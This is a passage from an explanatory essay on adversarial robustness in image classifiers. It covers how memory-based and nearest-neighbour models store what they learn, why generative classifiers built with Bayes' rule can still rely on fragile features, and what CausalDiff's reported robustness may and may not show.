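Both regimes learn by association, so in this model association alone does not make a network brittle. How the network stores what it learned also matters. That agrees with the work on feature averaging, where networks with a separate neuron for each cluster were robust. But the formula concerns the recall of one pattern, not a choice between classes, and it allows the attacker to replace a third or more of the values, which would be obvious in a photograph. Storing whole examples does not guarantee robustness on real data either. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled nearest-neighbour classifiers,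 which store whole examples, in 2016.

### Classifiers built from generative models

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

This seems closer to how photographs arise, because the animal exists before the pixels do. One might also expect it to resist small perturbations, since a wrong class would have to account for the whole image, not just a few telling patterns.

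This expectation fails in the earlier example with measurements A and B. A generative classifier that learns the exact average and spread of both measurements in each class ends up with the same fragile rule, the score $A + 40B$. B varies so little within a class that a small change to it makes the correct class look very improbable. A perfect model of the data can therefore be brittle if the data contain useful but fragile features.

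CausalDiff has produced the most favourable result on photographs so far. Even without purification, it was nearly as robust as the best adversarially trained network. On artificial data, most of its advantage came from modelling how the data arise rather than from separating causes from correlates, so generative modelling may help on its own. But CausalDiff runs a search for each image, which makes its gradients hard to compute, and it might prove much less robust against an attacker with better gradients.
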